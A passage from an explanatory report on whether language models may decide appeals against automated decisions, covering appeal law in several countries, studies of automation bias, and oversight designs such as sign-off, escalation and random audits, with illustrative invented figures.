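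State insurance laws generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, but federal rules for employer plans set their own requirements for appeals. A fiduciary (someone legally responsible for the plan) must conduct the review without deferring to the first decision, and can't be the person who made that decision or their subordinate. If the refusal involved medical judgement, the fiduciary must also consult a suitably trained health professional. A language model could assist with the review, but it can't serve as the fiduciary or the health professional.

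California also has a broader rule, due to apply from January 1, 2027, that covers automated decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and health care. Businesses must usually let people opt out, but they can avoid this by offering an appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the result. That reviewer has to understand the system's output, analyse it with other relevant information and consider what the appellant sends. If a person does comparable work before the first decision, the rule doesn't treat the decision as automated. Colorado's 2024 AI Act provided for a human appeal where technically feasible, but the legislature postponed the Act in 2025 before it took effect.

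Courts could strike down state rules of this kind, and Congress could override them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

None of this gives an American seller in Dana's position a general right to human review. Constitutional due process binds governments, not private marketplaces, so her rights come mainly from her contract and consumer and business law.

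### A right to review without a human

Brazilian law, unlike European law, does not require a human reviewer. Brazil's data protection law, passed in 2018, originally gave people a right to have a natural person review decisions based solely on automated processing. The government removed the words about a natural person before the law took effect, leaving only a right to a review. Congress tried to restore the requirement in 2019, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it, arguing in part that it would burden new companies.

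On its face, Brazilian law lets a company use a second algorithm to review a complaint about the first. A model that read the person's explanation and could reverse the original decision would arguably give them more than a cursory human review would. But a second model built on the same data could repeat the first one's mistake, and the person would have no right under that provision to take the matter to anyone else.

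China's Personal Information Protection Law lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights, and refuse a decision made by automated means alone. It doesn't set out an appeal the way the DSA does.

### Three ways to set up an appeal

The table applies these rules to three designs. In the third, the model can grant an appeal immediately but must pass every other case to a person.

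| Setting | Model decides alone | Model drafts, a person signs | Model may grant but not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large platforms in the EU | Unlawful | Lawful if qualified staff have real influence | Unsettled |
| Other significant decisions about individuals in the EU | Unlawful as the only appeal where Article 22 guarantees a human | Lawful if the person has real influence | Probably lawful if an exception applies |
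| App workers' suspensions, where EU states have adopted the directive | Probably unlawful | Lawful if the person really decides | Probably lawful |
| Significant decisions in the UK | Lawful only if a human is also available; stricter for sensitive data | Lawful | Probably lawful with the same safeguards |
| Public benefits in the US | Probably unlawful where the law guarantees a hearing | Probably lawful if the official weighs the evidence | Probably lawful if nobody opposes the claim |
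| Health insurance in California | Unlawful for medical refusals | Lawful if a clinician decides | Lawful |
| Health insurance in Texas | Unlawful for medical refusals | Unsettled | Probably lawful |
| Private marketplaces in the US | Generally lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Automated decisions in Brazil | Apparently lawful | Lawful | Lawful |

The third design fits the insurance laws almost exactly, and it follows Pasquale and Malgieri's view that agencies may automate approvals but not refusals. It fits the DSA less well. Article 20(6) covers decisions to uphold complaints as well as decisions to reject them, so a model that reinstated Dana by itself would violate it on the strict reading. The marketplace could argue that it was withdrawing its own suspension before the complaint needed a decision. Regulators have little reason to pursue a company for reinstating honest sellers too quickly,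 but they might pursue one that automatically reinstated counterfeiters.

Granting an appeal can also harm someone else. When a user complains that a platform left up an abusive post, granting the complaint removes another person's post. When a worker wins an unemployment appeal, the decision may go against the former employer. In such cases, a system that automates only grants also automates decisions against the other party, who may have the same right to human involvement.

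A company might let a model grant every appeal it finds convincing but forbid it to refuse any, leaving the rest to staff. Staff would know that the model had declined to grant the appeals they receive, so each referral would in effect be a recommendation to refuse. If they follow these recommendations almost automatically, the reasoning in the SCHUFA case suggests that the model has made the decision.

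## What human oversight would catch the model's mistakes?

People catch some of a model's mistakes, but they catch fewer when they see its answer first, have little time or find it easier to agree. A reviewer who rules without seeing the model's answer would probably catch more, but this would take much more staff time. Random audits correct few rulings, but they are the cheapest way to find out how many are wrong.

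### Experiments on checking a model's work

The experiment most similar to handling appeals used debt cases. If someone who is sued over a debt never responds, a US court can rule for the creditor by default, provided the papers meet certain legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant built on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. For each requirement, the assistant gave a recommendation on whether it was met and quoted the passages it relied on. Sixty-six law students checked real files from Los Angeles, some with the assistant and some without.

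The assistant raised the students' accuracy on the average requirement from about 88% to 94%, and they worked 26% faster. But the assistant alone would have scored about 93%, so the students added only about one percentage point, which could be due to chance. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, which by itself would have brought accuracy above 96%, so they must also have overruled the assistant fairly often when it was right.

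The most serious defects, such as a debt too old to sue over, should have prevented any judgment. Each group had 11 chances to catch one. Students without the assistant caught 8 and those with it caught 9, but the sample is too small to show whether the assistant helped.

The way a model presents its view also matters. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts on a mock social network and choose the law each post broke. For one group, an AI recommended a single law and gave a short reason. A second group saw AI arguments for and against several laws, and a third had no AI help. Everyone with AI help received good advice on one illegal post and bad advice on another.

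| | Single recommendation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 3 min 24 s | 3 min 56 s |

At face value, the better design depends on how often the AI is wrong. If $q$ is that share, showing arguments gives more right answers overall when

$$28q > 4.7(1-q),$$

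which means when the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time. However, the 4.7-point loss could be due to chance. If it is, showing arguments is better at any error rate.

Plausible mistakes did the most damage in this experiment, and irrelevant suggestions did the least. That is a bad sign for appeals, because a model usually gives a sensible-looking argument for a wrong ruling. But the participants were ordinary users reporting posts, and trained staff might do better.

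### Time and effort

Worledge and colleagues gave the students up to ten minutes per case. The court's own lawyers spend about four minutes on files that average 55 pages. In one random sample of requests, the court's human check rejected none, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. Lack of time may not be the only reason the court missed them, since the students also had an explicit checklist that the court doesn't normally use.

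Effort affects automation bias too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

Nevada's system encourages referees to accept the model's draft, because signing a draft is easier than rewriting one. The agency investigates each disagreement, which helps it find faults in the model but also gives a busy referee another reason to sign. An agency could reduce this pressure by asking referees for a short written reason whether they agree or disagree, and by also investigating a random sample of agreements.

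### The reviewer's own prejudice

Human reviewers may fail to correct a model's bias and may add their own. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, had 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for loans or jobs. Some worked alone, while others had advice from either a fair AI that ignored gender and nationality or a biased one that favoured men and Germans. Participants with the biased AI followed it as much as others followed the fair one, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

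When the professionals worked alone, they favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the preference for Germans, and the biased AI led them to favour men. The professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices just as much with an AI as without one. Both AIs were simple statistical models rather than language models, and none of the professionals followed them very closely.

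*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger influence in an experiment where 528 people screened résumés with a simulated AI. According to HR Dive, people who worked alone or with a neutral AI chose white and non-white candidates equally often. With a moderately biased AI, their choices matched its bias, whichever group it favoured. With a severely biased AI, their choices were only slightly less biased than its recommendations.

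Studies of real decisions show that human overrides can either add to racial disparities or reduce them. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes research on a bail reform in Kentucky, where judges were more likely to override the recommended default with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. It also describes child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania whose judgement narrowed the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were referred for investigation, from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. An appeals desk should therefore record in whose cases its staff overrule the model, as well as how often they do so.

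### Can oversight rules make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies on human oversight in a 2022 paper and argued that they can do harm. He claims that people mostly can't do what the policies require, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Requiring oversight therefore doesn't make a faulty system safe, but officials can adopt the system more easily because they can point to the person overseeing it. That person may then take the blame when something goes wrong.

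Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification and the evidence.

Some of the evidence for his first claim comes from his own research. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people made decisions about defendants awaiting trial. Seeing an algorithm's risk score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened racial disparities. His second claim fits the earlier evidence that even a cursory human check can make an algorithm's decision seem fair. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, published by Brookings and written by the researchers who ran the résumé experiment, reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that rules calling for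 humans in the loop fall short.

The strongest objection to these experiments is that many used people who knew little about the task and had little reason to care. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their work. In the other nine, the evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did their usual tasks.

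Lee and colleagues ran a much larger test at a selective US university. For each of 19,545 applicants, admissions officers saw a score from one of two algorithms, chosen at random. The algorithms were about equally accurate but put over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Seeing the more favourable score didn't meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission.

That is good evidence that experts don't always follow a machine, but it may not apply to a reviewer model, because a number from 1 to 10 is easier to ignore than a finished ruling with reasons. The officers may also have ignored useful information. The study can't show whether they did, because admissions decisions have no agreed right answer.

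*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, supports oversight more directly. Staff who used an algorithm produced smaller disparities by race, gender and income than the algorithm would have produced alone. They also did better than staff without it.

Supporters of oversight can add that catching a few mistakes is better than catching none, which is true if the agency would otherwise let the model decide alone. Green worries that the agency would otherwise not have used the model at all, in which case weak oversight could leave people worse off. Both sides could accept testing the oversight before launch, since the results above suggest that it works in some places and fails in others.

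### Signing off the model's draft

In the invented 1,000 appeals used earlier, the model upholds 710 first decisions, 45 of them wrongly, and reverses 290, 35 of them wrongly. Suppose checking a draft takes five minutes and ruling from scratch takes 15. The gap is similar in Los Angeles, where court lawyers spend four minutes on a case and Worledge and colleagues' research assistants took 14 minutes to review one carefully.

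Under sign-off, a staff member reads each draft that would uphold a first decision and either approves or changes it. If staff catch half of the wrongly upheld decisions, about 22 remain. Half is a reasonable guess because people in Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment still chose correctly 46% of the time when shown a single wrong recommendation. This review takes about 59 hours.

Staff can also overturn correct rulings. If they overturn 3% of the 665 correct refusals, they reinstate 20 sellers who should have lost while rescuing about 22 who should have won, so overall accuracy barely changes. That may still be worthwhile if a wrongly frozen account does more harm than a wrongful reinstatement, but people usually expect more from a human check.

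Staff who sign off on the model's draft decisions are likely to check them less carefully as the number of appeals grows. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that approving every decision turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many. A company can test for this by adding old appeals with known answers to the queue, each with a deliberately wrong draft decision. If staff approve most of these drafts, their sign-off provides little protection.

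### Ruling before seeing the model's answer

In this arrangement, staff read each appeal and rule on it before seeing the model's decision. When the two rulings differ, a senior reviewer decides. If this independent review catches 80% of the wrongly upheld decisions, 9 remain. Staff must read all 710 files, which takes about 178 hours.

If staff also disagree with 5% of the correct refusals, they add 33 disputes to the 36 mistakes they catch. The senior reviewer then has to decide 69 cases and could get some of them wrong.

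The 80% figure may be a little too high. Law students without the assistant caught 8 of 11 serious defects, or 73%, and at that rate about 12 wrongful upholdings would remain. The comparison is rough, because the students were checking documents against a list, while the mistakes left by a good reviewer model may be harder to catch than average.

The reviewers also aren't independent if both lack the same evidence, as they would in Dana's case if nobody called the wholesaler. An appeals desk might gain more from 100 phone calls than from 700 extra readings of the same files.

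There seems to be little direct evidence on this arrangement in real appeals. Sekwenz and colleagues' results support it indirectly, since people caught more mistakes when the AI didn't single out one answer. But those people still saw the AI's arguments, and the wrong answer came with stronger support than the others.

### Escalation

Escalation means passing a case from the model to a person. An appeals desk might escalate a case when the model reports low confidence, or when repeated runs or different models give different rulings. Escalation saves time if the model's mistakes are concentrated in those cases.

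Suppose the system escalates 200 of the 1,000 appeals to staff, including 27 of the 45 that the model would wrongly uphold. No person reviews the other 18, where the model was confident but wrong. If staff catch 80% of the 27 escalated errors, about 23 of the 45 remain. Staff spend 50 hours on the files, so the result is similar to sign-off and takes a similar amount of staff time.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a way to choose the confidence threshold with a statistical guarantee. The system rules on a case $x$ only if its confidence $c(x)$ is at least $\lambda$. The aim is that

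$$P(\text{model agrees with humans} \mid c(x) \geq \lambda) \geq 1-\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable rate of disagreement. The method first needs human rulings on a set of test cases, about 500 in most of their experiments. It starts with a very high threshold, counts the disagreements among the cases above it and calculates a pessimistic estimate of the true rate. It then lowers the threshold in steps for as long as that estimate stays below $\alpha$.

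The estimate of the disagreement rate is pessimistic because a sample may happen to contain too few disagreements. If the model agrees with people on all $n$ cases above the threshold, and the designers accept a 10% risk that the guarantee fails, the estimate is $1-0.1^{1/n}$. The designers need 22 cases without a disagreement to support a limit of 10%, and 230 to support a limit of 1%.

Jung and colleagues estimated a model's confidence by showing it examples of different people's past choices, having it imitate each person, and measuring how far the imitations agreed. They used this method because the model's stated certainty was usually too high. In a test on summaries, they used three models from 2024 or earlier, starting with the cheapest and sending low-confidence cases to the next. With a target of 90% agreement, the system ruled on 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of repeated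 trials. Accepting GPT-4's answer whenever it gave a probability of at least 90% covered 89.6% of cases but met the target in only 42% of trials.

People also disagreed more about the cases the system declined to judge. This suggests it escalated hard cases for good reasons, although the person who receives such a case may not find a clear answer either.

The guarantee covers only agreement with people, who can be wrong, and it counts both kinds of error together. If the same coverage applied to 1,000 appeals, the model would decide 557, and up to 56 of its rulings could differ from a human's without breaking the 90% target. All 56 could be wrongful upholdings, which is more than the 45 the invented model makes with no human check. An appeals desk should therefore set a separate and much stricter target for refusals.

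The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the test cases. It held when Jung and colleagues tried it on answers from chatbots not represented in the test set, but dishonest sellers may change their behaviour so that their cases resemble those the model confidently grants. The desk would therefore need fresh human rulings from time to time.

### Letting the model reverse but not refuse

The model could reinstate sellers by itself and leave every refusal to a person. In the invented example, 255 honest sellers get their shops back immediately, and staff decide the other 710 appeals. About 9 wrongful refusals remain if staff rule independently, but the number will be closer to the 22 left by sign-off if they treat each referral as a recommendation to refuse.

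The worse result seems likely because only 45 of the 710 appeals in the human queue deserve to succeed, or about 6%, compared with 30% of all appeals. A reviewer who refused everyone would be right 94% of the time and would soon learn that careful reading seldom changes the decision. The company could reduce this risk by adding 100 of the appeals that the model granted to the queue, which would raise the share that deserve to succeed to about 16%. To avoid delaying those sellers, it could reinstate them at once and give staff copies of their files to review.

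The arrangement also leaves the 35 wrongful reversals unchecked. That might be acceptable for a small shop whose buyers can get refunds, but not for a seller of car brakes. The company could limit automatic reversals to cases where a mistake would do little damage and an outside source has confirmed the decisive fact.

### Random audits

Experienced reviewers who don't know how the model ruled could audit a random 100 of the 710 suspensions it upheld. If they recognised every mistake, they would find about six suspensions that should have been lifted. The company could lift those six, but the other 39 people whose appeals were wrongly rejected would stay suspended.

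An audit is mainly useful for measuring the error rate, and a single small audit measures it imprecisely. Finding six errors in 100 files would be consistent with anywhere from about 17 to about 85 wrongful upholdings among the 710. Repeating the audit every week and combining the results would narrow the range. The company should also sample the 290 reversals, of which about 12 in every 100 would be wrong.

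Audits fail when the auditors repeat the original mistake. To avoid this, auditors need time to call suppliers and look up records, so the table below allows 30 minutes for each file. It uses the same invented figures as before.

| Arrangement | Wrongful upholdings left | Files people read | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human check | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Sign-off on refusals | About 22 | 710 | 59 hours |
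| Human rules first | 9 | 710 | 178 hours, plus disputes |
| Escalation of doubtful cases | About 23 | 200 | 50 hours |
| Model reverses, people decide the rest | 9 to 22 | 710 | 59 to 178 hours |
| Audit of 100 refusals | About 39 | 100 | 50 hours |

For a desk that can't have people read every refusal, escalation combined with a random audit is probably the best choice. Escalation prevents many wrong refusals in doubtful cases, and the audit can reveal mistakes that the model made confidently. Together they would take about 100 hours. Where the law requires a person to take part in every refusal, the desk would have to choose one of the arrangements that take more hours.

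### Asking appellants for more detail first

A company can also reduce the number of appeals that people have to read. The Reddit experiment described earlier tested one way to do this, using a bot called AppealMod. The bot followed a fixed script and was not a language model. Moderators made every decision.

The bot's form asked users to copy the reason for their ban, explain their behaviour and say what they would do differently. It also showed them five comments and asked which ones the community should allow. The median user who finished took just under five minutes.

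Atreja and colleagues report that moderators granted 42 appeals among the 442 users assigned to the bot and 48 among the 438 who appealed in the ordinary way. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to show that the form does no harm. Given these results, the form could have cut the success rate by half or raised it by about a quarter.

Some evidence suggests that the form tended to deter users whose appeals were unlikely to succeed. Atreja and colleagues trained a simple program on past appeals to predict from a user's first message whether the appeal would succeed. Users whose predicted chance of success was ten percentage points higher had about 40% higher odds of finishing the form. Only 9% of users who sent abusive messages finished, compared with 33% of the rest.

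The form also changed who got an answer. Moderators replied to 80% of the appeals they saw from the bot group and 60% of those from the ordinary group. But because so many users gave up, only 24% of all users assigned to the bot heard from a moderator. Atreja and colleagues didn't test whether the English form was harder for people whose first language isn't English.

Suppose a similar form deters 75% of the 700 undeserving appellants in the invented example and 20% of the 300 deserving ones. Staff would have 415 files to read instead of 1,000, but 60 honest sellers would drop out. That is more than the 45 the model would wrongly refuse, and none of the 60 would appear in the model's error rate. A company that adds questions should therefore contact a sample of people who gave up and investigate their cases.

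### What to publish, and when to stop

To judge whether a company's oversight works, outsiders need to see the model's errors and what the staff did about them. Publishing how often the staff agree with the model isn't enough.

| What to publish | How to measure it | When to stop the model from ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful upholdings | Random audits of refusals | The rate is clearly above a limit set in advance |
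| Wrongful reversals | Random audits of reversals, plus later complaints | The harm to other people is above a limit set in advance |
| Flip rate | Repeat runs and reworded copies of real appeals | It jumps after a change of model or instructions |
| Gaps between groups | Paired tests and live results | A gap persists that neither chance nor the merits can explain |
| How often people overrule the model | Staff decisions, plus old cases with planted mistakes | Staff miss most of the planted mistakes |
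| Time per file | The median and the fastest tenth of reviews | Staff don't have time to open the evidence |

A limit on the model's error rate needs a stopping rule that allows for chance. Suppose the company will tolerate 5% of refusals being wrong, and stops the model if an audit of 100 refusals finds ten or more errors. If the true error rate is 5%, the rule gives a false alarm about 3% of the time. If the true rate is 15%, it stops the model 94% of the time. At 10%, it stops the model only about half the time, so a company that wants to catch smaller problems needs larger audits.

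The overruling rate alone doesn't measure how well staff catch the model's mistakes. In the invented example, the model makes 80 mistakes in 1,000 appeals. If staff overrule it only ten times, they have missed at least 70 of them, but the company can't know this without an audit. If the model had made only 12 mistakes, ten overrulings could mean that staff caught all but two.

Time per file has a similar limitation, because a simple appeal may take only a minute. It is more useful when compared with the length of the file. The court lawyers spend four minutes on 55 pages, or about four seconds a page, so they can't be reading everything, whatever their guidelines require.

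The company also has to be able to stop the model. If the model handles 1,000 appeals a week and the company has staff for only 300, managers will be reluctant to switch it off when an audit finds too many mistakes. The company could plan for a partial stop, in which the model still grants clear cases but can no longer refuse anyone. Appellants would wait longer, but the model would make no more wrongful refusals.

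### What campaigners and platforms want

In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, sets out its position for companies and lawmakers. It says users should be able to appeal against decisions by people or machines and explain the context, and human moderators should decide those appeals promptly.

EFF also recommends that automated systems help moderators rather than replace them, and that companies disclose when and how they use automation. It says companies should regularly audit their systems for bias, particularly in conflict zones and in languages with little training data. They should also assess and report how their moderation affects human rights, and hold outside suppliers to the same principles. EFF asks lawmakers not to require automated moderation, even indirectly, and not to dictate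 technical choices that favour or disfavour particular speech.

Automated moderation can fail badly in particular languages. EFF cites leaked Meta documents showing that the company's systems for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* calls for continual evaluation of how well automated systems perform for the most vulnerable users. A company that audited only a random sample of all appeals might see too few from a small language group to notice a failure, so it should sample such groups more heavily.

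EFF's position would rule out a model that decides appeals alone, including one that only grants them. It seems to allow a model to sort or summarise appeals, and perhaps to draft rulings. But "decided by human moderators" could describe either a careful independent review or a moderator signing off on the model's draft after ten seconds. The recommendation would be stronger if EFF asked companies to show how many of the model's mistakes their moderators catch.

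Platforms reply that they have too many cases for people to read. Checkstep's *Who watches the automated watchmen*, by a former member of Meta's adult nudity team, says that team received reports on more than a million pieces of content a day and that the work had to be automated. Checkstep sells moderation technology, so it has an interest in the argument, but the article also accepts EFF's requests for transparency and appeals. EFF acknowledges that automation can spare moderators some disturbing material.

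The argument from volume is stronger for first decisions than for appeals. Atreja and colleagues note that moderators permanently banned over 4.9 million users from Reddit communities in 2021, and that if 5% appealed, there would be roughly 250,000 appeals. At 15 minutes each, these would take about 62,500 hours, or a year's work for around 35 full-time staff. That would be a heavy burden for volunteers, but a large company could afford it. Appeals that need telephone calls or long hearings would cost much more.

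Delay is the better argument for automation. Suppose 1,000 appeals arrive each week and staff can decide 500. After ten weeks, 5,000 people are waiting, and a new appellant will wait ten weeks for a decision. An honest seller could go out of business in that time, even if the eventual review is excellent. If the model grants 290 appeals a week immediately, the queue after ten weeks is 2,100 and the wait is about four weeks. Hiring enough staff would remove the queue, so a company that uses the backlog to justify automatic refusals should also publish what that hiring would cost.
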